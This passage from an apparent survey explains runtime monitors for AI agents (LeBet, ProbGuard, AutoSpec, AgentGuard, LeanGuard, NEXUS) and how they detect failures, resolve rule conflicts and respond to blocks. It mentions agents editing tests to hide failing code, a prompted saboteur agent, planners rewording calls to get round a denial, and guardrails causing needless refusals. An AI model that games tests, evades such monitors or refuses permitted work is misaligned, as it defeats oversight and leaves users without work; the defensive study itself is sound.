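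A good monitor fires on a small share of the steps in successful runs and a large share in failing runs. To score a candidate monitor, LeBet tracks this share as each run proceeds, and takes the highest value for each successful run and the lowest for each failing run. The score is the gap between the two groups, after setting aside the worst 10% of successful runs and 60% of failing ones. LeBet presumably sets aside so many failing runs because these predicates can't distinguish many of them from successful runs.

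### Betting on the next step

A single firing means little, so LeBet keeps a running total of evidence. The total starts at 1, and each step multiplies it:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $X_t$ is 1 if the monitor fires at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reference level $p_0$ is the share of steps on which the monitor may fire without causing concern, and $\lambda$ sets how much each step counts. LeBet interrupts the run when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small error budget. It updates the evidence from the first step but can interrupt only within a monitoring window that the builder chooses.

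Suppose $p_0$ is 0.1, $e^\lambda$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the bar is 20. The denominator is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. A step on which the monitor fires multiplies the evidence by 4/1.3 = 3.08, and a quiet step multiplies it by 1/1.3 = 0.77. Three firings in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 3.08, then 9.47, then 29.1, which passes the bar if the window is open. If the window opens two quiet steps later, the evidence has dropped to 17.2, which is below the bar, so the run continues. Slightly more than four quiet steps cancel one firing, so the evidence grows in the long run only if the monitor fires on more than about 19% of steps.

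The formula describes a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at every step that the monitor will fire. If the chance of a firing is 0.1, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.08 + 0.9 × 0.77 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in twenty, however long the gambler plays. LeBet can therefore check the evidence at every step, and the risk of a false alarm doesn't build up over a long run. The evidence can also fall, unlike the frustration score in Modgil's faulty replays.

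If the reference level is right for all successful runs, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. Some successful runs will exceed the level, so the bound is $\alpha$ plus the share of runs that do. Learning the level from a limited sample adds further error terms.

### When past runs resemble the next one

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*: among successful runs, and separately among failing runs, the past runs and the next one must be equally likely to occur in any order. This is weaker than assuming independence, but it rules out systematic differences between past and future runs. If the shop switches to a new planner or gives the agent another tool, its old runs may no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

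Chen and colleagues also assume *stability*, which roughly means that replacing some training runs with similar ones rarely changes the learned monitor's firing rates by much. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so there is good reason to trust the mathematics. A builder still has to judge whether the two assumptions fit the agent.

### LeBet on coding tasks

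Chen and colleagues ran Ministral 3 8B, a small model, on the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, and it solved fewer than a fifth of them. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which puts the bar at 100, and allowed interrupts, which ended the run, between steps 50 and 500.

| | Failing runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by LeBet | 29 | 3 |
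| Allowed to finish | 69 | 19 |

Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens. *Output precision*, the share of finished runs that solved their task, rose from 18.33% (22 of 120) to 21.59% (19 of 88). The agent solved three fewer tasks than it would have without the monitor, so the benefit is lower token use. A company could use the saved tokens for further attempts, but the study did not test this.

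The false-alarm rate was 13.64%, or 3 of 22 successful runs. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%. The evidence that the rules recognise failing runs is also modest, because stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would interrupt about six successful runs on average, and three or fewer about one time in ten. Each task had only one run, so the monitor may also have learned to recognise hard tasks, as other failure predictors have.

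The learned settings made LeBet behave much like a step limit. In training, the monitor fired on up to 68% of steps in successful runs and at least 88% in failing ones, apart from the exceptions that the score allows. The reference level was halfway between, at 0.78, so each firing multiplied the evidence by only about 1.066. Even if the monitor fired on every step, the evidence could not reach 100 before step 73. The median stopping point for the 29 stopped failures was also step 73, so at least 15 of them stopped at the earliest possible step, after the monitor had fired every time.

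Two of the seven learned rules help explain this. One fires if the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps earlier, and another fires while the agent has repeated few actions. Both conditions hold at the start of every run, so the monitor is close to a 73-step limit that exempts runs with enough quiet steps. This may be a sensible policy, but Chen and colleagues compare it only with letting every run finish, and a plain 73-step limit might have done as well.

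Two of their examples show that the evidence value can be the same for an agent that is stuck and one that would have succeeded. In the first, the agent kept repeating an edit although the text it wanted to replace was not in the file. In the second, the agent had changed the default permissions for uploaded files by step 19 and would have solved its task. The monitor fired on every step of both runs, so both reached an evidence value of 102.57 at step 73 and LeBet stopped them.

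### Predicting an unsafe state

Waiting 73 steps is acceptable when the delay only wastes tokens, but not when a robot is about to spill water. AgentSpec's rules can block an action just before it happens, which may still be too late for a car that needs time to brake. *ProbGuard*, a later monitor from the AgentSpec team, first called Pro2Guard, estimates whether a run is heading toward a violation.

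ProbGuard turns each moment of a recorded run into a symbolic state, such as "holding water, laptop nearby". From how often one state follows another, it builds a *discrete-time Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The probability $h(s)$ of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ is the average over the possible next states:

$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \to s')\, h(s')$$

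An unsafe state has a value of 1 and a safe ending has a value of 0.

Suppose the records of a robot carrying water include 200 moments when it was away from electronics. It then finished safely 180 times and moved near a laptop 20 times. From 50 moments near a laptop, it spilled water on the laptop 15 times, moved away 10 times and finished safely 25 times. Let $a$ be the risk of eventually spilling water on the laptop when the robot is away from electronics, and $b$ the risk when it is near a laptop. Then $a = 0.1b$ and $b = 0.3 + 0.2a$, so the risk is about 3% away from electronics and 31% near a laptop.

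ProbGuard interrupts the agent when the probability of staying safe falls below a limit that the user sets. With a limit of 80%, it would interrupt this robot as it approached the laptop, before it began to pour.

In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a limit that produced no false alarms. Stricter limits extended this to as much as 38.66 seconds. Both figures are maximums, so typical warnings may be much shorter. In household tasks, prompting the planner to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% compared with no monitor, but the robot completed only about four-fifths as many tasks. A stricter version that halted the robot reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed even fewer tasks.

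The accuracy of these predictions depends on the recorded runs and the choice of states. In the example, the 30% chance of an immediate spill is estimated from 50 moments near a laptop, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 45%. With only two such moments, the estimate would be almost useless. ProbGuard analyses how many runs a builder needs to certify the chain under standard assumptions, and adds constraints to keep the symbolic states meaningful.

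If the state leaves out something important, more data won't fix the predictions. For example, if the state doesn't record whether a mug has a lid, the chain assigns the same risk to mugs with and without lids. The probabilities also depend on the planner that produced the runs, so a new model may need a new chain.

### Repairing handwritten rules

Past runs can also show where existing rules go wrong. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from deployed AgentSpec rules and runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It suggests that the labels could come from everyday work, when staff approve or reject the actions an agent asks about.

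AutoSpec replays the runs and collects the safe ones that the rules flagged and the unsafe ones that they missed. It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for the simplest logical statement that fits a set of examples. Here the statement should be true of the missed runs and false of the wrongly flagged ones. AutoSpec uses the predicates in this statement to propose edits, which can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a new rule. It tests the edits on the labelled runs, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats.

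Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags every network call. The rule wrongly flags nine scripts that only run a package manager, which is a program that downloads software components. AutoSpec therefore adds an exception for package managers. The revised rule still misses a script that sends stolen credentials through a separate process, which its check for network calls does not detect, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for code that reads credentials and contacts an external host.

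In the paper's example, the two actions happen at different steps, but the paper's rules test one event at a time. The new rule would therefore work only if one of its predicates also checked earlier steps in the trajectory.

The study scored the rules by F1 on 191 runs of code and 100 household robot runs. The expert rules scored 0.698 on code, where they raised many false alarms, and 0.493 on the household tasks, where they missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. AutoSpec raised these scores to 0.980 and 0.933.

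Ma and colleagues seem to have mistakenly described those results as coming from held-out runs. The household results include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, and both scores are identical to those the paper reports for the runs used to refine the rules. In a separate, more trustworthy test, rules learned from 70% of the runs scored 0.957 on the remaining code runs and 0.842 on the remaining household runs. On those household runs, one alarm in five was false and the rules missed one unsafe run in nine.

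Even the code result may be better than the rules would achieve in practice. Ma and colleagues had a language model generate the safe examples and prompted it to avoid triggering the security predicates. Real harmless code isn't written to avoid them, so it would probably cause more false alarms.

The logic search seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a simpler ranking of predicates, the final score on code fell from 0.98 to 0.20. The full method took 20 seconds and the simpler ranking took 4, but the difference is unimportant because the learning happens outside the agent loop.

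### Turning failures into written guardrails

Some faults are easier to describe in words than in predicates. For example, a coding agent that is supposed to fix a bug may instead change the test that exposes it. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) converts such failures into conditional instructions. Each instruction has up to five parts: when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what the agent should do instead, and the stage of work it concerns.

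In the example of the altered test, the instruction applies when the task calls for a fix to the source code. The agent should fix the code and rerun the test. It must not change the test to hide the failure, unless the task asks it to correct the test.

Dai and Wang extracted one finding from each of 461 abnormal runs and merged them into 15 guardrails. They kept guardrails separate if their conditions, exceptions or safe alternatives differed. The agent loads only the guardrails for the type of work it is about to do. AgentGuard adds the guardrails to the prompt and cannot intercept an action, so they are advisory. A builder could enforce some of them in code. A monitor can easily detect an edit to a test file, but it must also determine whether the task allowed the edit.

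The evaluation used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones outperform. The agent attempted each of 100 new tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without them. Each task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Share of runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
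| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible harmless work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

A fully successful run had no abnormal behaviour, handled the planted problem and completed all the harmless work it could. The drop in completed harmless work was not statistically significant, but when the reviewers assessed the guardrails' effect on each run, they found that 55 of the 300 guarded runs lost harmless work. In 29 of these, the guardrails also prevented an abnormal action. Another 25 had no gain in safety, and the remaining one had a new abnormal action. In 100 other runs, the guardrails prevented an abnormal action without any loss of harmless work.

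The size of the improvement is uncertain. The reviewers could see the added instructions, so they knew which runs had guardrails. The planted problems resembled those that had produced the training failures, and every test run used the same software project. Ordinary work contains fewer such problems, so the guardrails would have fewer chances to help and might still cause unnecessary refusals.

### Learned and handwritten rules

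A programmer can read a learned rule and check each of its conditions without understanding why the combination should predict failure. For example, one of LeBet's rules requires at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps, at most two failed tests in the last 16, and fewer than eight failed tests in the first 50. By contrast, the shop's identity rule has an obvious purpose, so an employee can tell when it no longer serves that purpose.

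AutoSpec's rules are closer to handwritten ones. Ten practitioners rated them 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 4.83 for ease of modification, compared with 3.45 and 2.73 for explanations from a language model that classified the same runs. The study was small and did not compare AutoSpec's rules with the expert rules they came from.

Learned rules can cover hazards that no expert wrote down, but only if those hazards occur in past runs and the predicates can detect them. AutoSpec had only 16 to 24 predicates for each type of agent. It can combine these, but it cannot learn a rule about a fact that none of them records. A handwritten rule can forbid a disaster that has never happened, so the shop can require an identity check before it has ever lost money to a fraudster.

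A handwritten identity rule still applies after the shop upgrades its planner, although a new store-credit tool may bypass it. But LeBet's step counts and ProbGuard's probabilities describe how a particular agent used to behave, so they may become wrong, without any error message, when the agent changes. Each month, the shop should compare how often the monitor fires with how often it fired in training, and collect new runs if the rate shifts.

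When a monitor stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded, so the data for retraining the monitor lacks outcomes for the runs it may have been wrong to stop. To collect some of these outcomes, operators can let a random sample of flagged runs continue when a mistake would do little harm.

The shop should also limit which rules a program may edit. Most customers who have not yet entered the code are honest, so a program that learns from labelled refunds could find that the identity rule blocks many legitimate payments and add an exception for small amounts. This might improve the score on past runs, but a fraudster could then make many small claims. The shop can let the program propose changes to rules about wasted effort but require a person to approve any change to the identity rule.

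## Detecting conflicts between plans, facts and agents

A refund agent's plan fails if it assumes a parcel was lost when the courier's record shows a delivery. The agent may still be confident and may have followed every protocol, so a monitor can catch the conflict only by comparing the plan's assumption with the record. Other kinds of conflict require different comparisons.

| Conflict | Example in the shop | Test |
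|---|---|---|
| Plan and world | The plan assumes a lost parcel, but the courier has delivered it | Compare the current state with the state when the planner made the plan |
| Two agents' results | One agent reports a lost parcel, another reports that the customer returned it | Compare matching fields, or test a condition that both results must meet |
| New event and current task | The fraud team freezes an account while the agent is busy with another customer | Compare the priorities of the event and the task |
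| Two rules | One rule allows the refund and another blocks it | Collect the responses of all matching rules and check whether they differ |

### A plan that no longer fits the world

The simplest check is whether the agent's information is still current. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must run its tests before committing a change. A test run from before the latest edit doesn't show whether the new code works, so the rule allows the commit only if the tests passed after that edit. The shop's monitor could look up the order again just before each refund and compare its status with the one the planner saw.

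This works when one field settles the matter. A robot rescuing objects from a fire faces many changes at once, most of them unimportant. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, combine them in a staleness score:

$$\text{staleness} = w_1 \times \text{time} + w_2 \times \text{movement} + w_3 \times \text{objects} + w_4 \times \text{hazard}$$

The four terms measure the time elapsed, the robot's movement, changes in the objects and changes in the hazard since the planner made the plan. Each $w$ is a weight. When the score reaches a set limit, the program discards the plan and has the planner make a new one.

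The object term is the share of objects that have changed, with each object weighted by one plus its value. If a bag is worth 5 and a hairbrush 1, their weights are 6 and 2. The term is then 6/8 = 0.75 if only the bag has moved, and 2/8 = 0.25 if only the hairbrush has.

The score measures change, which is not quite the same as conflict. It rises when the robot rescues an object or moves, so a plan that is going well looks increasingly stale. Because the score is a sum, one decisive change can also fail to push it over the limit. In the shop, for example, a status of "delivered" should trigger a new plan by itself.

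Zheng and colleagues tested their agents in simulated fires, floods and winds that continued while the model was thinking. Under these conditions, the share of value that GPT-5 rescued from fires fell from 0.73 to 0.35. A planner that stored several steps in advance and used the staleness score averaged 0.40 across the three hazards. Adding a second model to check each action while the robot carried it out raised the average to 0.44. Both versions used the staleness score, so this comparison does not isolate its effect.

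*ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) repairs plans locally instead of discarding them whole, which would also throw away steps that are still sound. The affected agent retries, rolls back or delays its own step and notifies the agents that depend on it. If that leaves a poor schedule, the agents reorder the steps waiting in their queues, but they stop once the drawbacks of moving work outweigh the benefits.

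In the factory example, five jobs share three machines and the schedule takes 19 units of time. One machine then breaks down from time 5 to time 8. Delaying its steps, and the steps that depend on them, lengthens the schedule to 26 units. Two of the delayed steps are the last in their jobs, so no other step depends on them. Moving these to the end of the queue lets two other steps start 7 units earlier and shortens the schedule to 22 units. Moving one of those two steps forward carries a penalty of 1, which the 4 units saved outweigh. In the refund case, a local repair would keep the order lookup and the identity check and redo only the decision about the money.

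Chang and Gerng had systems plan a family dinner and then revise the plan after a flight delay. ALAS produced a valid schedule in all ten runs, while DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, failed in seven of ten. But the prompt announced the delay, so no system had to detect it. ALAS also had its own memory and a separate validator, so the test does not isolate the effect of local repair.

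### Results that cannot both stand

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, describes a coordinating agent that splits a request, such as a trip to San Francisco, into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary. It gives each goal to a sub-agent. Before the work starts, the system attaches conditions that code can check, such as a confirmed ticket for under $400. If a sub-agent returns free text or an image, a small model extracts the relevant fields. A verifier then reports whether the result achieves the goal, along with a score:

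$$S = \frac{\text{hard conditions met}}{\text{all hard conditions}} + \lambda \times \frac{\text{soft conditions met}}{\text{all soft conditions}}$$

A monitor should not interrupt on this score alone. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a result that meets three of four hard conditions and every soft one scores 1.25, higher than the 1 scored by a result that meets every hard condition but no soft one. The monitor should use the yes-or-no verdict to decide whether a result is acceptable, and can then use the score to rank the acceptable ones.

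Two results can also each meet their own conditions and still conflict, like the flight and the evening show in Zhou's example. Detecting this requires a condition that covers both goals, perhaps that the flight lands at least two hours before the show starts. OrchVis flags the two goals, suggests repairs for the user to choose from, and pauses only the affected branches, so the hotel search can continue. Zhou presents the design without an evaluation.

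Code can compare results only if the important facts are in matching fields. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one security case, an agent named the right computer in its written account but entered a decoy in the field that determined which computer to isolate. A monitor that compared only the written accounts would have missed the error.

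Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Such checks happened only where the protocol enforced them, as when code compared two sets of numbers and rejected the difference. One shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim about restocking in 18 days contradicted a warehouse list with units available, but it still abandoned the purchase. These findings favour an enforced check that holds the step until someone resolves the contradiction. The study relied partly on automated labelling, and it shows that these failures occur but does not establish how common they are.

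### Agents that talk well and act badly

Sometimes only the agents' behaviour reveals a conflict. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, built a cooking game in which four agents, all running GPT-5.4-mini, had three minutes to serve as many soups as possible. In three quarters of the games, a hidden prompt made one agent a saboteur. Code checked for repeated targets, moves that a validator had rejected, loops, stalled pots and stuck agents, and when it found one of these, it prompted an agent to start a correction dialogue. A cooldown, or minimum wait between triggers, kept the agents from talking endlessly.

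The code did not include the sign it had detected in the prompt, so the agent had to work out the cause from the record. This was hardest when the saboteur left half-prepared ingredients on inconvenient tables. Teammates named that player in 97% of games, but only 31% of games had a message that both named the player and described the problem. In 64 of 90 games, they repeated a request without adding new information. Including the trigger's reason in the prompt would be an easy improvement to try.

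Heo and colleagues also compared two prompts. The weak one had agents point out bottlenecks, and the strong one also had them identify who was to blame.

| Saboteur's behaviour | Soups, weak prompt | Soups, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Promises one thing and does another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over other players' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

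When there was no saboteur, agents blamed each other for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the accused. The strong prompt adds 2.1 soups when a saboteur misplaces ingredients and loses 3.0 when everyone is honest. If every game were one of these two kinds, the prompt would raise the average number of soups only if more than 59% of games had a saboteur. These figures measure the effect of the prompt, not the detector, which ran in every game and whose contribution is therefore unknown.

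### Why agreement is weak evidence

A monitor that looks for contradictions finds none when every agent makes the same mistake. Suppose three agents are each wrong about 10% of parcels. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about one parcel in a thousand. If they all repeat the same courier record, all three are wrong about one parcel in ten.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents reading one shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even with a majority vote or a judge who could see the original material. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a resource and the others stopped trying.

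Repeated samples from one model share its faults, and using different models only partly avoids this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or are both highly accurate. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.755 and 0.781, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.524 to 0.597.

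*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared faults, because even sound forecasters can have correlated errors when outcomes are uncertain. For example, two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical "errors" on every toss.

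Agreement can still be useful when the models don't see each other's work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models from different families separately solve each problem once. On AIME, a mathematics competition, choosing the most common answer beat the alternatives by up to 20 percentage points. Wrong answers to such problems can be many different numbers, so they seldom form a majority. A yes-or-no question such as "Was the parcel lost?" has only one wrong answer, so models are much more likely to agree on it by accident.

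*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes two tests for a unanimous vote. One checks whether the agents' reasons match, and the other retrieves evidence against the answer and counts how many agents still vote for it. The shop could show its agents the neighbour's signature and see whether they still consider the parcel lost. The shop should also record where each claim came from, so that the monitor counts independent sources instead of agents.

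### An urgent event during another task

Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, simulated agents at work in a large company. In one scenario, the system is planning routine turbine maintenance when an air compressor fails, and the nitrogen supply will fail in 18 minutes. A language model reads each new event, decides whether it belongs to an existing task, and assigns a priority. Code then ranks the tasks:

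$$\text{score} = b\left(1 + 0.1\max\left(0,\tfrac{\text{age}}{\text{mean age}} - 1\right)\right) + 0.5 \times \text{share of steps completed}$$

The base $b$ is 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high priority. If the turbine plan is half finished and no older than average, it scores 1.25. The compressor failure scores 3, so it preempts the plan.

The system can switch to urgent work only at fixed points. One version chooses one step at a time and checks for urgent work after each agent call returns. The other follows a preset plan and checks after a set number of calls. Neither can switch while waiting for an agent to reply, a limit Lima and colleagues also encountered with their robots.

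| Mean wait for urgent events | Under 10 agents | 20–80 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, in order of arrival | 21 s | 79 s | 107 s |
| Step by step, with preemption | 15 s | 68 s | 56 s |
| Planned in advance, in order of arrival | 108 s | 323 s | 305 s |
| Planned in advance, with preemption | 42 s | 81 s | 79 s |

This study comes closer than the others to isolating the trigger's effect, because each comparison keeps the same underlying orchestrator. But the new layer both reorders the queue and interrupts the current task, so some of the gain may come from reordering alone. The table includes how long urgent events waited but leaves out the delays to the tasks they displaced. The simulated agents also replied faster than real ones would.

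The age bonus is meant to keep routine tasks from waiting forever, but it is too weak to do this reliably. A low-priority task that nobody has started ranks equally with a new high-priority one only when its age is 21 times the average age in the backlog. That average includes the task's own age, so this requires at least 21 tasks in the backlog.

Some events belong to the current task and should update it. If a customer writes again to say that a neighbour had the parcel, the shop should add that message to the open refund case. With 200 agents, the layer that merged related events raised the share of expected answer content from 34% to 57% in the step-by-step system and from 35% to 56% in the other system.

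The shop needs a stopping point just before the refund call, but there should be none between marking an order as refunded and paying the customer. The shop should also set the priority of fraud alerts in code, based on the sender, because a model that infers urgency from the text could rank an impatient customer's message above a terse alert.

### Rules that demand different responses

Suppose the planner proposes the £80 refund before the customer has entered the code. A loyalty rule allows refunds under £100 to long-standing customers, the confidence rule sends the case to a person, and the identity rule blocks the call. Because these outcomes conflict, the monitor must have a way to choose between them.

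*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) compares the rules' priority numbers first. If those are equal, denial beats approval, which beats permission. Any remaining tie goes to the more specific rule, and then the version decides. With equal priorities, the identity rule wins and the monitor blocks the refund. But if the loyalty rule has a higher number, the refund goes through, because strictness matters only when priorities are equal. *Agentao* (2026) avoids this by running hard safety checks before any ordinary rule, and the identity rule should be one of those checks.

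Under "the strictest response wins", no rule can cancel another's refusal. In *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), rules can only refuse or terminate a request, so adding a rule never makes the policy more permissive. The operator also sets an order that decides which action to take when several rules fire. The shop could rank the actions, from strictest to most lenient, as ending the conversation, blocking the call, referring it to a person and allowing it. The monitor would then block the £80 refund until the customer enters the code. When the planner proposes the refund again, the confidence rule would send it to a person.

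The cost is that false alarms accumulate. If each of ten rules independently blocks 2% of legitimate refunds, together they block about 18%.

A strict order must also allow deliberate exceptions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a policy that bans exporting regulated data unless there is a credential signed by an issuer named in the policy. The shop could make a similar exception for the customer who proved her identity by telephone. A signed record from the telephone system, tied to her order, would override the block.

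Ranking rules by strictness fails when inaction also breaks a rule. Suppose the shop must pay approved refunds within 14 days, and on the last day the customer has not entered the code. Blocking the payment would miss the deadline, but making it would break the identity rule. The shop has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or have the monitor alert a person while there is still time to reach the customer.

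## Choosing what happens after a rule fires

The identity rule has blocked the £80 refund because the customer has not entered the code. She is still waiting, and her case still has to be settled. The table lists the usual responses, roughly in order from those that use the fewest resources to those that use the most.

| Response | When it fits | What to save | When to give up on it |
|---|---|---|---|
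| Run a validator | Code or another model can settle the doubt | The exact proposed call | After one check of the same call |
| Return the reason and let the planner retry | The planner can supply what is missing | The broken rule and the number of earlier denials | After two or three denials of the same action |
| Roll back | The last action did harm and is reversible | The state before that action | If the restored state fails a check |
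| Replan | A fact behind the plan was wrong | Completed actions and confirmed facts | If a second plan fails for the same reason |
| Pass to a stronger model | The facts are available but the planner mishandles them | The request, the confirmed facts and the pending call | After one handover |
| Ask a person | The decision needs authority or knowledge that no model has | Everything needed to resume hours later | At a set deadline |
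| Stop | No other response is safe or worth its cost | A list of what is done and what is not | |

The limits in the last column keep the planner from repeatedly proposing the same blocked refund. They are reasonable starting points rather than optimal values found by measurement.

A validator is a good first response when one more fact would settle the matter. If the confidence rule pauses a refund at 0.55, the monitor can look up the neighbour's signature before the shop spends £10 on a review. Checking the same call again against the same facts adds little, so if the result is inconclusive, the monitor should use a different response.

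### Giving the planner a reason

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how much explaining a block helps. Their monitor checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean and runs the call only if the policy permits it. They tested it on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop, an airline and a telecom company, with a language model playing the customer.

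Five Qwen models, all small by current standards, attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. The first had no guard. In the second, a guard reported only that a call had not run. In the third, the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

| Task success | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
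| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Denials without reasons lowered task success by 3.8 points, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Denials with reasons lowered it by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The difference between the two could also be chance (p = 0.13), so this is only weak evidence that giving reasons raises task success.

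The largest model did worse with reasons than with bare denials, but the reasons probably did not cause this. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials, and for 35 of those, its run in the condition with reasons contained no denials, so it never received a reason. Each model attempted each task once per condition, and a small difference early in a conversation can change the outcome. For the same reason, the 2B model's apparent gain from having a guard may not be real.

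The evidence that reasons changed what agents did after a denial is better. With reasons, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02). A reason reaches the planner only after a block, so it should distract it less than AgentGuard's standing instructions, which kept some runs from completing harmless work.

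Most of the lost success was in the online shop, where the success rate fell from 73.9% without a guard to 66.0% with a guard that gave reasons. One shop rule allowed only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and it contributed to 158 of the 1,702 stopped calls. A more accurate rule might have prevented some of this loss. The guard did stop every call that the Lean policy forbade. Without it, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 runs.

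### Matching the response to the missing requirement

Sankar and colleagues also sorted 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them. The last column of this table adds a response that would suit each group.

| What the agent needed | Denials | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 | List the tools the agent may use |
| An earlier step, such as authentication | 298 | Name the missing step |
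| Different argument values | 252 | Name the faulty value or suggest another |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask the customer |
| No call, because the action was already done | 191 | Report that it is done and continue |
| No call, because the policy forbids it | 153 | Refuse, and offer a person if the customer objects |

In 344 cases, or 21%, no corrected call could have helped. Prompting the planner to try again would have wasted tokens or led it to look for a way around the rule. The reason given to the planner should therefore include whether a retry is possible.

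The shop should count denials by what the denied call was meant to do, because a planner can try for the same effect by rewording the call or switching tools. A refund and a store credit for the same order should share one count. The count should reset only when a relevant fact changes, such as when the customer enters the code. If nothing has changed after the second denial, the monitor should choose another response.

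Code can find the correction itself for some faulty values. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that tries up to 32 changes to a denied call and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. It found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88 cases, the change redirected a refund to the order's original payment method.

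The team ran this search on recorded denials, so no agent received its suggestions. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction without help, and 16 of those tasks succeeded. Only 7 of the other 66 tasks succeeded, though agents that find the right correction may be doing better in general. A permitted call also isn't always what the customer wants. If she asked for the money on a new card because the old one is closed, the shop should ask her before accepting the suggestion.

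### Choosing a response by severity

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads the agent's plan before any tool runs and chooses one of four responses: allow the plan, return it for revision, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. They assigned these responses penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, respectively.

Nine rules and a check of the tool arguments label each problem as low, medium, high or critical. A small statistical model also estimates the plan's overall risk between 0 and 1. NEXUS then applies these tests in order:

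1. Two or more critical problems lead to a block.
2. One critical problem leads to a block if the risk is at least 0.75, and otherwise to a confirmation.
3. A high-severity problem leads to a confirmation.
4. A medium-severity problem leads to a revision.
5. A risk of at least 0.70 leads to a confirmation, and any other plan can run.

NEXUS chose the right response for 64% of 128 test plans, which came from the same generator as the training data. A version that used only the rules chose correctly for 37%, so the risk score helped, mainly by turning confirmations into blocks.

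A harder test used 200 plans written without reference to the rules' vocabulary. On the 48 plans rated ambiguous in the benchmark, NEXUS was fairly good at detecting risk, with an F1 of 0.84, but it reportedly never chose the right response. That result may be an error, because the paper's tables conflict. One shows that NEXUS correctly asked for confirmation in 48 of the 54 cases that needed it, while another shows no correct responses in a group of 16 such cases.

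The paper consistently reports that 40 of the 200 plans needed revision and that NEXUS sent none of them back for it. NEXUS asked for confirmation of 25 and allowed 15 to run. Because of the order of its tests, only a medium-severity problem can lead to revision, whatever the risk score, and the rules did not recognise one in these plans.

Each unnecessary confirmation means a person has to deal with a problem the planner could have fixed, such as an £800 refund on an £80 order. GPT-4o, which is much older than today's best models, judged the same 200 plans and chose the right response for 55.5%. Detecting a problem seems easier than deciding what to do about it, for a language model as well as for rules. GPT-4o also took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS.

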